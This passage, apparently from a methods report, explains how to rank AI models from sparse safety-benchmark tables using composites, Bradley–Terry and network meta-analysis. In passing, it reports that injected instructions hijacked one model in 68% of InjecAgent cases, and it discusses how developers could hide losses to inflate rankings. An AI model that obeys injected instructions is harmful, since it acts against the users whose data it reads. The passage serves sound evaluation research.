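Model size may also affect which benchmarks can be ranked together. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models and found that many answers were too garbled or irrelevant to count as either safe or harmful. Such answers usually get half a point, which rewards a model for failing to understand the question. The paper also found that treating them differently changed the rankings substantially. Two benchmarks that rank large models similarly may therefore rank small ones differently.

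### Separate rankings, profiles and composites

Once the benchmarks are grouped, the simplest option is to publish one ranking per risk. Each ranking has a clear meaning, and nobody has to decide how many privacy failures are as bad as one hijacked agent. However, each ranking uses only part of an already sparse table. Splitting a table as empty as Stanford HAI's by risk would leave almost nothing to compare.

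Another option is a profile, which shows each model's result on every risk side by side without an overall order. In the study by Wang and colleagues, o3-mini scored 0.77 on AgentHarm and 0.87 on InjecAgent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 and 0.71 (higher is safer on both). Because o3-mini did better on both, it ranks higher overall however much each risk matters. But in many pairs, each model does better on some risks, so a reader can't tell from the profile alone which one to choose.

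A composite score always produces a ranking because it combines the risks into one weighted number. Two models in the same study have almost opposite results. The last three columns show their composite scores, with AgentHarm's weight given first.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | 40/60 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.548 | 0.605 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.542 |

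With the same measurements, GPT-4o-mini is well ahead if AgentHarm gets 40% of the weight, and Llama-3.1-8B is well ahead if AgentHarm gets 60%. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment about how much each risk matters. That judgment can be hidden because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, a plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. Adding a second refusal test to the table would double the influence of refusal without anyone deciding that it should.

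The direction of each score matters as well. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so averaging the three cancels out much of what they measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores made the composite much more coherent, and 25 well-chosen questions could then reproduce its ranking almost perfectly. But the reversed composite measures how strict a model is, so a model can improve its score by refusing harmless requests. This is a good reason to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

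The main objection to composite scores is that strength on one risk can hide failure on another. With equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B gets a middling 0.605, although injected instructions hijacked it in 68% of the InjecAgent cases where it gave a valid answer. Its good AgentHarm score doesn't reduce that risk for a company that wants an agent to read customers' emails. The AgentHarm score may also reflect inability rather than refusal, since the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe and this is a small model.

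There is also little evidence that composite scores are stable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well models' average safety scores would hold up if the benchmarks and surrounding software changed. The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models the interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that the data can't justify using a single safety index in deployment decisions, but can't show that such an index is worthless either.

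Defenders of composites can reply that buyers and regulators need a summary. A buyer usually has to pick one model, and a regulator may have to decide whether a model is acceptable. If they get eight separate rankings, they will combine them anyway, probably with weights they never write down. This is a good argument for providing a summary, but not for giving everyone the same one. A bank and a homework app face different risks, so they should use different weights.

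Weights also need a justification, and benchmarks rarely provide one. In safety engineering, the importance of a failure depends on how likely it is and how much harm it does. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Regulation doesn't yet provide a justification either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but say such rules often let developers choose the prompts, graders and thresholds. A developer that could also choose the weights would have another way to raise its model's rank.

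For most purposes, it is probably best to publish a separate ranking for each risk and let readers apply their own weights. If a publisher wants a composite ranking, it should state the weights, show which positions change under other reasonable weights, and set a minimum score for each risk. With a minimum of 0.5, neither model in the table would qualify, whatever the weights.

When results are missing, an analyst should fill gaps within each group of similar tests before combining the groups. If a model has no prompt-injection results, its refusal scores are of very little use for predicting them. The model should have no composite score until someone runs a prompt-injection test, or else a range that covers both good and bad outcomes.

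## Ranking from sparse paired comparisons

In the example, A tied for last place on published averages because it skipped the easiest test. An analyst can avoid this problem by looking only at which model did better when two models took the same test. A hard test lowers both scores, so its difficulty doesn't change the winner.

Each test that two models share then counts as a contest, which the safer model wins. The ten published scores contain eight contests. A beats B three times and C once, B beats C twice and D once, and C beats D once, while A and D have no test in common.

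The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn contest results into a ranking. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes uses ranging from tennis and chess to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two language models' answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

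Bradley–Terry gives each competitor i a positive strength γᵢ. The chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A model with a strength of 3 therefore beats a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of contests. It is often easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, uᵢ = ln γᵢ, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Each probability depends only on the difference between the two models' u's. Adding 5 to every u leaves every probability unchanged, so contests can't determine the overall level. Analysts usually set it by making the u's add up to zero. Not knowing the overall level is an important limitation for safety, because the top-ranked model could still comply with most harmful requests if its rivals comply with even more.

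To estimate the strengths, an analyst looks for the values that make the observed results most likely. If i beat j in wᵢⱼ contests, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = Σ wᵢⱼ ln(γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ))

where the sum covers every ordered pair. At the maximum, each model's actual number of wins, Wᵢ, equals the number that the fitted strengths predict. Zermelo rearranged this condition into a rule for improving a guess, where nᵢⱼ is the number of contests between i and j:

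new γᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)]

Suppose X beats Y in 6 of 10 contests, Y beats Z in 7 of 10, and X never meets Z. Every strength starts at 1. X has 6 wins, so its new strength is 6 / (10/2) = 1.2. Y has 4 + 7 = 11 wins and gets 11 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.1, while Z has 3 wins and gets 0.6. X is now twice as strong as Z. This ratio rises to 2.7 after the second round and 3.1 after the third, and eventually settles at 3.5.

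*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) introduced a rule that was faster than Zermelo's on every dataset tested, often by a wide margin. On X, Y and Z, it reaches 3.5 in the second round if the analyst updates the models one at a time. Fang and colleagues note that updating them all at once can prevent the rule from converging.

### Comparing two models that never met

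For a simple chain like this one, multiplying the odds gives the same answer. X beats Y with odds of 6 to 4, or 1.5, and Y beats Z with odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The odds that X beats Z are therefore 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5, a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25, as in the indirect comparison of A and D through B.

The estimate is very uncertain. The variance of a log-odds estimate is roughly one divided by the number of wins plus one divided by the number of losses, and the variances of the two links add up:

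(1/6 + 1/4) + (1/7 + 1/3) ≈ 0.42 + 0.48 ≈ 0.89

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.94, so the 95% interval for the log-odds is 1.25 ± 1.85. As a probability, that is about 0.35 to 0.96. This range includes 0.5, so the twenty contests don't establish that X is stronger than Z.

Comparing two models through a chain is inefficient. The twenty contests give an estimate of X's chance of beating Z that is about as precise as six or seven direct contests would give, and each extra link adds variance. Ten times as much data, with results of 60–40 and 70–30, would narrow the interval to 0.66–0.86.

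### When a ranking exists

Two models can be ranked against each other only if a path joins them in the evidence graph, which links models that have been compared directly or have taken the same benchmark. Suppose A and B had published results only on benchmarks 3 and 4, and C and D only on benchmark 1. It would be impossible to tell whether A is safer than C, because doubling the strengths of both A and B would leave the probability of every observed comparison unchanged. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025) state in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* that there is no basis for ranking one group against the other.

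Finite estimates require more than a connected graph. Ford proved in 1957 that they exist only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. X, Y and Z meet this condition because each neighbouring pair has wins in both directions.

The running example doesn't meet this condition. A never loses, so raising its strength always makes the results more likely, and its best estimate is infinite. D has the opposite problem because it never wins. Neither A nor B ever loses to C or D. The wins still clearly give the correct order, A, B, C, D, but the model can't estimate how far apart the four are.

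This is common when data are sparse. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare five of their own answers using only four comparisons, the fewest that can connect five items. Ford's condition always fails with so few comparisons, because removing any one of them splits the answers into two groups, and no answer in the group with that comparison's winner has lost to an answer in the other group.

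### How a penalty can decide the ranking

The usual fix is to penalise extreme strengths. Instead of maximising ℓ alone, the analyst maximises

ℓ − (λ/2) Σ uᵢ²

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. Every estimate is now finite, whatever the results. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that the u's follow a bell curve around zero. A related method adds invented contests to the data, for example by giving every model half a win and half a loss against an imaginary average opponent.

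The size of the estimated gaps depends on the penalty, λ. From the same eight contests, A's estimated chance of beating B is 98% with λ = 0.01 and 71% with λ = 1. Either number mostly reflects the analyst's choice of λ, so readers need to know λ to interpret it.

It can also change the order. Suppose a fifth model, E, takes only benchmark 4 and scores 72, which beats A's 70 and B's 66. E now has two wins and no losses, while A has four wins and one loss. Fitting all five models at two penalty strengths gives these values of u:

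| Model | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| B | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| C | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| D | −0.78 | −0.31 |

E ranks first with the weaker penalty and A ranks first with the stronger one. The stronger penalty pulls every model's score towards the middle, but A's stays higher because A has more wins. E beat A on the only test they both took, so A leads only because of the stronger penalty. Favouring the model with the longer record may still be reasonable, since a single test is weak evidence that E is safer.

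Chaudhury and colleagues tried a range of penalties. Their results got worse when the penalty was stronger than λ = 1 and were stable when it was weaker. That finding is specific to their task, so other analysts should try a range of penalties on their own data and report any changes in the ranking.

### How many comparisons are enough

Most of the theory assumes that each pair among n models is compared with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Each model then has about np opponents. When p is below ln(n)/n, at least one model will probably have no opponents, making it impossible to rank.

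This threshold is 4.6% for 100 models, or about 228 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and 0.7% for 1,000 models. Early proofs required far more comparisons. Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that the estimates converge on the true strengths if every pair is compared, and a 2020 proof required p to be around (ln n)³/n, which is 33% for 1,000 models. According to Fang and colleagues, later work lowered the requirement to a constant multiple of ln(n)/n, the lowest possible rate.

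But "converge" only means that the largest error shrinks towards zero as the number of models grows. It may still be huge for any real table. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, simulated 2,048 competitors with true u's between roughly −1.5 and 1.5. Each competitor met about 34 others, once each. The worst error in the difference between two competitors averaged 4.08, which is larger than the whole range of true values. With 16,384 competitors and about 96 opponents each, it was still 2.31. (These are the worst errors among millions of pairs. In a group of 20 from a similar simulation, the average error was 0.34.)

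The total number of contests can also be misleading, because comparisons between groups of models can depend on the few contests that link them. Suppose 20 evenly matched models are split into two groups of ten. Every pair within a group meets 100 times, but only one pair links the groups, and it meets 10 times. Even with these 9,010 contests, the 95% interval for the chance that a model beats one from the opposite group is about 0.22 to 0.78 if neither is in the linking pair. If all 190 pairs met five times each, 950 contests would narrow the interval to 0.36 to 0.64.

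Safety results could easily follow this pattern. If Chinese and American developers mostly use different benchmarks, one model tested on both sets might be the only link between the two groups. More testing within each group would do very little to show which group's models are safer.

Han and colleagues proved a result that covers bottlenecks and doesn't require chance to pick the pairs. For any sufficiently well-connected set of contests, if the true strengths aren't too far apart, the error in the estimated difference between i and j is very likely to be at most a constant times

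√(Rᵢⱼ ln n) + (ln n)² / g

Rᵢⱼ is small when many short, separate paths join the two models. It is the effective resistance between them in an electrical circuit whose wires are the contests. Network meta-analysis also uses this resistance. The other quantity, g, measures how well connected the whole graph is. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) explains that g is zero if the graph is in two pieces. It is small if the graph has a severe bottleneck.

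Earlier bounds of this kind got worse when some competitors had far more contests than others. The new bound doesn't, so it is a better fit for AI, where a few famous models have most of the results. If the pairs are chosen at random, the guarantee requires only that the least likely pair have a probability somewhat greater than (ln n)²/n. Extra contests between popular models don't weaken it.

Uneven numbers of comparisons can still make the intervals unreliable. When Han and colleagues gave 20 of 8,192 competitors many more opponents, the average error within that group fell from 0.34 to 0.039. But the 95% intervals for those pairs then contained the true difference much less than 95% of the time, because they had become narrow enough for a small bias in the estimates to matter. The ranks of the most heavily tested models may therefore look more certain than they are.

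Indirect comparisons did well in a more realistic test by the same researchers. They took the record of who played whom in men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, which covers 1,076 players and 124,005 matches but only about 11% of the possible pairs. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to simulate new results for those matches and checked the intervals for nine pairs of players, including four that never met. The intervals contained the true difference 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. This is good evidence that chains of comparisons work when Bradley–Terry is true, but it doesn't show that real tennis players or language models follow it.

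### What the theory assumes about the choice of pairs

All of these results assume that once the pairs are fixed, each contest is an independent draw with the Bradley–Terry probability. Fang and colleagues point out that this implicitly assumes the choice of pairs is unrelated to the competitors' strengths, which may not be true in real networks.

*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) starts with a random set of pairs and lets an adversary who has seen that set add any others. The adversary has much less power than a developer who selects which comparisons to report. It can only add pairs, and must do so before anyone knows the results, while a developer can run a test, see a loss and delete the result.

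Deleting even a few losses does real damage. If X's developer hides two of X's four losses to Y, the published record is 6–2, and the odds of X beating Y rise from 1.5 to 3. The estimated chance that X beats Z then rises from 0.78 to 0.88, although nothing about the results between Y and Z has changed. More data of the same kind would make the wrong answer look more precise. (Private testing on Chatbot Arena raises the same concern.)

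The conditions of a contest can also favour one side. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds a term for this, as in sports where the home team has an advantage:

log-odds that i beats j = uᵢ − uⱼ + h

In Yan's simulations, leaving out the home advantage, h, caused an error that didn't shrink as the number of competitors grew. A developer that tests its own model with favourable settings has something like a home advantage. An analyst can estimate h if the same model has results both with and without those settings. But if some developers always use favourable settings and others never do, the data can't separate the advantage from extra strength.

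### What is lost when scores become wins

Using only wins removes the effect of difficulty, but it also discards the margins. Suppose P beats Q by one point on each of three benchmarks and loses by 40 points on a fourth. Bradley–Terry uses only the 3–1 record and gives P a 75% chance of winning the next contest. For safety this is a serious loss of information, because the 40-point gap is probably what a buyer most needs to know about.

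Ties are another problem, and they are common on safety tests. On InjecAgent, for example, nearly all of Li and colleagues' models tied. An analyst can count a tie as half a win for each side or use an extended statistical model that includes a separate probability of a tie. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

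If results for individual prompts are public, each prompt can count as a separate contest. This gives far more contests, but most are ties. If two models give safe answers to 95 and 97 of the same 100 prompts, they can differ on at most eight, and only the prompts where they differ affect which of the two ranks higher.

Wins from the same benchmark also aren't independent. A benchmark that k models have taken yields k(k − 1)/2 wins from only k scores. If a grader was too harsh on A's answers to benchmark 2, that error would affect A's comparisons with both B and C. Software that treats the wins as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow.

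*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares forecasting systems, gives each question a total weight of one and divides that weight equally among the pairs of systems compared on it. This prevents a question from gaining influence just because many systems answered it, but the results of its comparisons are still correlated.

The Plackett–Luce model goes further and treats each benchmark's whole ranking as a single result. It imagines picking the best model, then the best of those left, and so on, with chances proportional to strength. For benchmark 2, where A came ahead of B and B ahead of C, the probability is

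γA / (γA + γB + γC) × γB / (γB + γC)

This avoids counting a ranking of three models as three separate contests. It still ignores margins, and A's estimate is still infinite.

Finally, a single strength per model can't represent a cycle. Suppose three benchmarks rank P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ. P beats Q on two of the three, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same strength and predicts even chances for every pair, although each pair's actual record is 2–1. Cycles are most likely when benchmarks measure different risks.

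### A ranking of 51 models

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) applied the method to a real table of benchmark scores in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. The 12 benchmarks test how well models understand space and objects, as a robot would need to, so they measure ability rather than safety. The table covered 51 models, and they filled 564 of its 612 cells, but only by running 159 of the missing tests themselves.

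The choice of benchmarks can change a ranking based on a plain average. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked models similarly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Merging each pair into one column of scores moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine.

The Bradley–Terry ranking used four benchmarks, chosen because they separate models well and overlap little. On each benchmark, every pair of models with scores counted as one win for the higher scorer, whatever the margin. The models' strengths were fitted with a weak penalty of 0.001 and converted to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The leader, a Tencent model, had a rating of 2251 and the runner-up had 2032, which implies the leader would win about 78% of contests between them.

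The fit used 4,231 votes derived from 185 scores. Each score was used in about 46 votes on average, so one faulty test run could change dozens of them. Every vote had equal weight, so benchmarks with scores for fewer models had less influence. The two benchmarks with scores for all 51 models contributed 1,275 votes each, while BLINK, with 41 models, contributed 820, about a third fewer.

The missing scores are a bigger concern. Six of the top ten models, including all of the top four, lacked a score on one of the four benchmarks. The missing score was always for BLINK or MindCube, since every model had scores on the other two. The top models may well have done fine on the missing benchmark, but the ranking relies on their other results being a good guide to it.

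That assumption is weak here because the selection favoured benchmarks whose scores are weakly correlated. The correlation between BLINK and VSI-Bench, one of the tests that every model took, was 0.002. Choosing tests with little overlap is sensible if every model takes all of them, but it makes any missing scores harder to estimate from the others. This is another reason to rank models within groups of similar tests when a safety table is sparse.

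### An earlier method based on rank positions

The 2023 method by Himmi and colleagues also uses only the order of the models on each test. It fills gaps by averaging over every place a missing model could have taken. On benchmark 1, B beat C and C beat D, but A is missing. A could have come first, second, third or last, with 3, 2, 1 or 0 wins, so the method gives A the average of 1.5 wins. It then adds up each model's wins across all the tests, and this total is called a Borda count. The method beat simple averaging when Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random.

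In the example, this gives 8.92 wins for A, 5.58 for B, and 4.75 each for C and D. That is much better than the published averages, which put C and D on top. But C and D tie even though C beat D on the only test they both took. Bradley–Terry with λ = 1 correctly ranks C (−0.46) above D (−0.73) because it accounts for the strength of A and B, the models C lost to. Fang and colleagues note that Borda-style counts are quick and robust but don't use indirect comparisons.

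The choice of method can change which system ranks first. In Himmi and colleagues' tests on four collections of language tasks, their method and simple averaging picked the same system in only 10% to 52% of trials. Those tests deleted scores at random, so they don't show how a method performs when developers choose what to leave out. In that case, the Borda count can reward a developer for skipping tests its model would do badly on. D would finish last on every test it skipped and earn no wins, but the Borda count gives it 1.5 wins for each blank.

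## Ranking by network meta-analysis

Bradley–Terry counts a one-point win the same as a 40-point win, whereas network meta-analysis uses the size of each difference. It is the usual method in medicine, where researchers also have to compare treatments that no single study has tested together.

*Network meta-analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 26 trials of 11 psychological treatments for depression. Only 20 of the 55 possible pairs of treatments appeared in the same trial. A network meta-analysis estimates the differences between the other 35 pairs through chains of trials, and it uses the same chains to make its estimates for the 20 directly compared pairs more precise.

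The method carries over to AI with a change of names:

| Medicine | AI |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Model |
| Trial | Benchmark |
| Arm (the patients in a trial who get one treatment) | Filled cell in the score matrix |
| Patients | Prompts |
| How ill the trial's patients were at the start | How difficult the benchmark is |

Benchmarks are in one way easier to analyze than trials, because every model tested on a benchmark normally gets the same prompts, while a trial gives each treatment to different patients.

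Researchers usually draw the network with a line between any two treatments that were in the same trial. Davies (2025) points out in *The bipartite structure of treatment-trial networks reveals the flow of information* that such a graph can't properly represent a trial of three or more treatments. Davies instead puts treatments on one side and trials on the other, and links each treatment to the trials that included it. A score matrix already has this form, since every filled cell links one model to one benchmark.

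### Differences that add up

Network meta-analysis compares differences between treatments rather than raw results. Davies and Galla (2022), in *Network Meta-Analysis*, explain why with the example of age. More patients will die under every treatment in a trial with older patients, so death rates from different trials aren't comparable, but the gap between two treatments may still be similar. Likewise, a harder benchmark can lower every model's score while leaving the gaps between models similar.

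Write d(A,B) for the number of points by which A is safer than B. The method assumes that these differences satisfy the consistency equation:

d(A,D) = d(A,B) + d(B,D)

With N models, an analyst therefore has to estimate only N − 1 differences and can get the rest by addition. The equation expresses the assumption of transitivity. Consistency is a separate property, which holds when direct and indirect estimates agree in the data.

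The simplest application is Bucher's method, the indirect comparison through B that put A 12 points ahead of D. Suppose the noise in each published score has variance s². A's lead over B, averaged over three shared benchmarks, has variance 2s²/3, and B's lead over D on one benchmark has variance 2s². The two leads come from different benchmarks, so their variances add, and A's lead over D has variance 8s²/3. This calculation leaves out some evidence, because C also links A to D.

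An analyst also has to decide whether A's true lead over B is the same on every benchmark. A fixed-effect analysis assumes it is, and that published leads differ only because each benchmark has a limited number of prompts. A random-effects analysis lets the true lead vary across benchmarks around an average, with variance τ². Lu and Ades set out an influential Bayesian version of this approach in 2004.

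The choice matters a lot for safety tests. If A and B give 90% and 86% safe answers to 400 prompts, sampling noise gives the difference a standard error of about 2.3 points. If τ is 10 points, the standard error for A's average lead is about 10.3. Using 40,000 prompts would only reduce it to about 10, so an analyst who wants a precise average needs more benchmarks rather than longer ones.

Random effects give more realistic intervals when benchmarks disagree, but they don't remove bias, because they treat each model's variation across benchmarks as chance. If D is reliably good at resisting one kind of attack and nobody has published that test, a larger τ will widen D's interval without moving its estimate closer to the true value.

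### The additive fit

When several models take each benchmark, it is easiest to work with the scores themselves:

score = model effect + benchmark effect + noise

In *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, Bailey and Cameron (2011) use the same equation for experiments where, for example, each field has room for only some of the treatments. As with Bradley–Terry, we can estimate only the differences between models, because adding a constant to every benchmark effect and subtracting it from every model effect leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

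The analyst chooses the effects that minimise the sum of squared errors across the published scores. In the running example, setting B's effect to zero makes the benchmark effects equal to B's own scores of 92, 86, 76 and 66. A's effect is +4, since A beats B by 4 points on all three shared benchmarks. C's is −4 and D's is −8. These effects reproduce all ten published scores exactly, so the sum of squared errors is zero, the lowest possible value.

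The fit also predicts the six missing scores. A should score 92 + 4 = 96 on benchmark 1. C should score 72 and 62 on benchmarks 3 and 4, and D should score 78, 68 and 58 on benchmarks 2 to 4. The completed rows average 84 for A, 80 for B, 76 for C and 72 for D, which are the true averages.

The fit works this well because the example has no noise and the gaps between models never change. With real scores, analysts must also decide at least which scale to use. If B scored 98 on an easy benchmark, this fit would predict 102 for A, which is impossible. Analysts of pass/fail results often avoid this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. But changing the scale can make benchmarks disagree. A leads B by 4 points on every benchmark, yet the lead in log-odds is 0.38 on benchmark 2 and 0.18 on benchmark 4.

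### Variance as electrical resistance

The statistician Gerta Rücker showed in 2012 that variances in a network meta-analysis combine like resistances in a circuit. Two links in a chain add their variances, just as two resistors in series add their resistances. Separate chains between the same two models work like resistors in parallel, where the reciprocals add:

1/R = 1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + …

The variance of the estimated difference between two models equals the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole circuit.

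For a score matrix, the circuit has one point for each model and one for each benchmark, and each filled cell is a wire with resistance s². Bailey and Cameron prove the result for blocks of equal size, but the same algebra works when benchmarks test different numbers of models.

Take A and B. Benchmarks 3 and 4 each provide a path of two wires, with resistance 2s². The remaining path starts with the wire from A to benchmark 2. From there, current can reach B directly (s²) or go through C and benchmark 1 (3s²), and these two routes together have a resistance of 3s²/4. The whole path therefore has a resistance of 7s²/4. D is a dead end and carries no current. Measuring resistance in units of s²,

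1/R = 1/2 + 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/7

so the variance of A's lead over B is 7s²/11, or about 0.64s². The three shared benchmarks alone would give 0.67s², so the detour through C helps a little. If both models had taken all four benchmarks, and nobody else's scores entered the calculation, the variance would be 0.5s².

D connects to the circuit by a single wire with resistance s². The rest of the circuit, from benchmark 1 to A, has a resistance of 13s²/11, found by solving a pair of equations because its paths cross and the series and parallel rules don't apply. The variance of A's lead over D is the sum of the two resistances, 24s²/11, or about 2.18s². This is lower than the 2.67s² from Bucher's method because the fit also uses C's scores.

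If s is 2 points, the differences and their 95% intervals are:

| Comparison | Estimated lead | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 7s²/11 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| B over C | 4 | 10s²/11 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| C over D | 4 | 19s²/11 | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| A over D | 12 | 24s²/11 | 6.2 to 17.8 |

The leads in the first three rows are all 4 points, but we can't conclude from the scores that C is safer than D. A's lead over D is three times as large, so we can conclude that A is safer than D even though that comparison has the largest variance.

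The circuit also shows how much each score affects the estimate. If one unit of current flows from A to D, the current through each wire is the weight of the corresponding score. All of the current passes through D's only score, so a 5-point error there changes A's estimated lead over D by 5 points. Only 3/11 of the current passes through A's score on benchmark 4, so the same error there changes the lead by 1.4 points. Davies and colleagues use a closely related method, based on random walks, to calculate how much each direct comparison contributes to an estimate. An analyst could use these weights to decide which published results to double-check.

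### Benchmarks that test many models

Most benchmarks test more than two models, which medical researchers would call a multi-arm trial. As with pairwise wins, the resulting differences aren't independent.

The additive fit handles this automatically, but software that takes pairwise differences as input has to adjust for it. Rücker's solution replaces a trial of m treatments with m(m − 1)/2 two-treatment trials and gives them larger variances so that the combined result is correct. For a benchmark with three models, each pair gets a variance of 3s² instead of 2s².

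Without the adjustment, a benchmark that covers many models looks far more informative than it is. The true variance of the difference between two models on one benchmark is 2s², regardless of how many other models were tested. Treating the 45 pairs from a ten-model benchmark as 45 separate trials would give a variance of 0.4s², a fifth of the true value.

### Testing whether the evidence is consistent

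Analysts can use the scores to test transitivity only where the evidence graph has loops. Suppose P beats Q by 4 points on one benchmark and Q beats R by 3 on another. If transitivity holds, P should beat R by 7, but on a third benchmark that includes both P and R, P wins by only 1.

Node-splitting compares the direct estimate of a difference with the indirect one to check whether they disagree by more than noise would explain. Here they disagree by 6 points. The direct estimate has variance 2s² and the indirect one 4s², so with s = 2 the standard error of the disagreement is about 4.9 and the p-value is 0.22. The inconsistency is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The analyst would then combine the two estimates, giving the direct one twice the weight, and report that P leads by 3 points.

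But the test could reliably detect only a large disagreement. The true disagreement would have to be about 14 points, more than the gap between A and D, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A second test, for **design-by-treatment interaction**, covers the whole network at once. A design is the set of models that a benchmark tested. In the running example, benchmark 1 has the design BCD, benchmark 2 has ABC, and benchmarks 3 and 4 share AB. The test checks whether the gaps vary more between designs than within a design.

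Fitting seven free effects to ten scores leaves three independent checks. The first compares A's lead over B on benchmark 3 with its lead on benchmark 4, and any difference is ordinary variation within a design. The second compares A's lead over B on benchmark 2 with its lead on benchmarks 3 and 4. The third compares B's lead over C on benchmark 1 with its lead on benchmark 2. None of these checks involves D's score, since D took only one benchmark. If D would score 90 on benchmark 4, as in the variation discussed earlier, no consistency test could detect this from the published scores.

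Sparse safety tables make this worse. Often no two benchmarks were run on exactly the same set of models, so an analyst can't separate ordinary variation from inconsistency. Testing many models on one benchmark doesn't help, because within a single benchmark the score difference between models A and C always equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

In *Comparative effectiveness of statins, metformin, and vitamin D, for prevention of preeclampsia*, El-Khouly, Mahgoub and colleagues (2026) combined eight trials with a total of 4,078 women at high risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Their design-by-treatment test found no significant inconsistency, but they warn that with so few trials and loops, this isn't evidence that the results are consistent. For a sparse table of AI safety results, checking whether the benchmarks have similar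 prompts, graders and settings is probably more useful than relying on a p-value.

### Networks in separate pieces

El-Khouly and colleagues' analysis also had a bigger problem. They counted each dose of vitamin D as a separate treatment, which split the trials into two groups with no treatment in common. One group compared daily doses of vitamin D with each other, and the other compared a placebo with a statin, metformin and a monthly dose of vitamin D. They state that no comparison between the groups is possible. But their abstract gives the effect of 4,000 units of vitamin D a day "compared with placebo", and that dose belongs to the group without a placebo.

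AI tables can split in the same way, and some models may have no connections. In Stanford HAI's table of developer-reported safety results, four of the seven models had no scores, so a network meta-analysis couldn't rank those four.

The safest response is to publish a separate ranking for each disconnected piece of the network. Another option is to merge treatments, such as all doses of vitamin D or all versions of a model. This may reconnect the network, but it assumes that the merged versions are equally safe.

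Some disconnected networks can be rejoined through components that their treatments share. r-universe's *Network Meta-Analysis using Frequentist Methods* (2025), the manual for the software package netmeta, describes additive models for combinations of treatments, which the package includes alongside Rücker's method. Suppose one group of benchmarks tested P alone, P with a safety filter, and Q with the same filter, while another group tested Q alone and R. Comparing P's scores with and without the filter gives the filter's effect. Subtracting that effect from Q's filtered score gives an estimate for Q alone, which connects P to R. This only works if the filter improves P's and Q's scores by the same amount.

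One can also assume that the benchmarks in both groups are equally hard on average. This always produces a ranking, but it is the same assumption that put C and D on top in the published averages. Testing one model from each group on a shared benchmark is much better, if someone can fund it.

### Two analyses of language models in medicine

Two papers have used network meta-analysis to rank language models. Their rankings are based on accuracy on medical questions rather than safety, and the models are now old, but the rankings face most of the problems that a safety ranking would.

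Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, combined 168 studies that each tested at least two models. They built a separate network for each of six tasks. The largest, for exam questions with fixed answers, covered 105 studies, 33,838 questions and 30 competitors, including "people". They compared the competitors using odds ratios and ranked them by SUCRA. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, interpret a competitor's SUCRA as the average share of competitors that are worse than it.

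ChatGPT-4o ranked first on exam questions with a score of 0.92, followed by Aeyeconsult, also with 0.92, and ChatGPT-4 with 0.81. The order changed a lot between tasks. Gemini scored highest for sorting cases by type or urgency, at 0.96, but only 0.28 for naming the correct diagnosis first, a task on which people ranked highest. Using a separate network for each task was the right choice because a pooled ranking would have hidden these reversals.

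Some of the exam results are hard to believe. Aeyeconsult, a chatbot for eye doctors built on GPT-4 and ophthalmology textbooks, ranked second among all competitors, but that rank assumes its lead on eye questions would carry over to the rest of medicine. GPT-3 scored 0.77 and its successor ChatGPT-3.5 only 0.43, probably more because of which studies included GPT-3 than because of its medical knowledge.

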